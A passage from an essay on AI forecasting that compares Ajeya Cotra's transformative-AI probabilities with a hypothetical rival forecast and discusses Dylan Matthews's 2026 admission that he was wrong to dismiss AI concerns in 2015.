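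The forecasts also differ less than their medians suggest. Cotra gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031. Suppose another forecaster had given it 40%. If it arrives by then, the other forecaster will have given the right outcome four times as much probability as Cotra did. If it doesn't, Cotra will have given the right outcome one and a half times as much, 90% against 60%. Cotra's median date has not arrived, so nobody can yet say it was wrong. Still, progress since 2020 has been much faster than her model assumed, and she moved her own date earlier. Yudkowsky has the better case about the direction of the error. His claim about funding is harder to judge, because the people who know how the organisation made its decisions are mostly the people he is criticising.

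The journalist Dylan Matthews admits to a much larger overcorrection in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026). In 2015 he was alarmed that many attendees at a conference of effective altruists wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for *Vox* in which he worried that a technology that did not exist was distracting a charitable movement. He now says he was obviously wrong.

He blames two habits of thought. He assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, but they turned out to be worse at prediction, or less interested in it, than he had supposed. He also distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He took self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people seemed too speculative to consider. Neither habit involved finding a mistake in a particular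 forecast.

Matthews now trusts the people who expected rapid progress much more than he used to, and he cites their recent forecasts, in which they mostly erred by underestimating revenue. But he remembers the conference partly because some of the people he met there became important in AI, and he now works for Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The people he praises also disagreed about dates and dangers, so being right that AI would matter doesn't make any one of them reliable about when HLMI will arrive. He mentions that an earlier group of futurists, the Extropians, made some very bad predictions.

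The change he describes is fairly modest. He is still extremely sceptical of forecasts that AI will make the economy grow by 30% a year, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed them outright.
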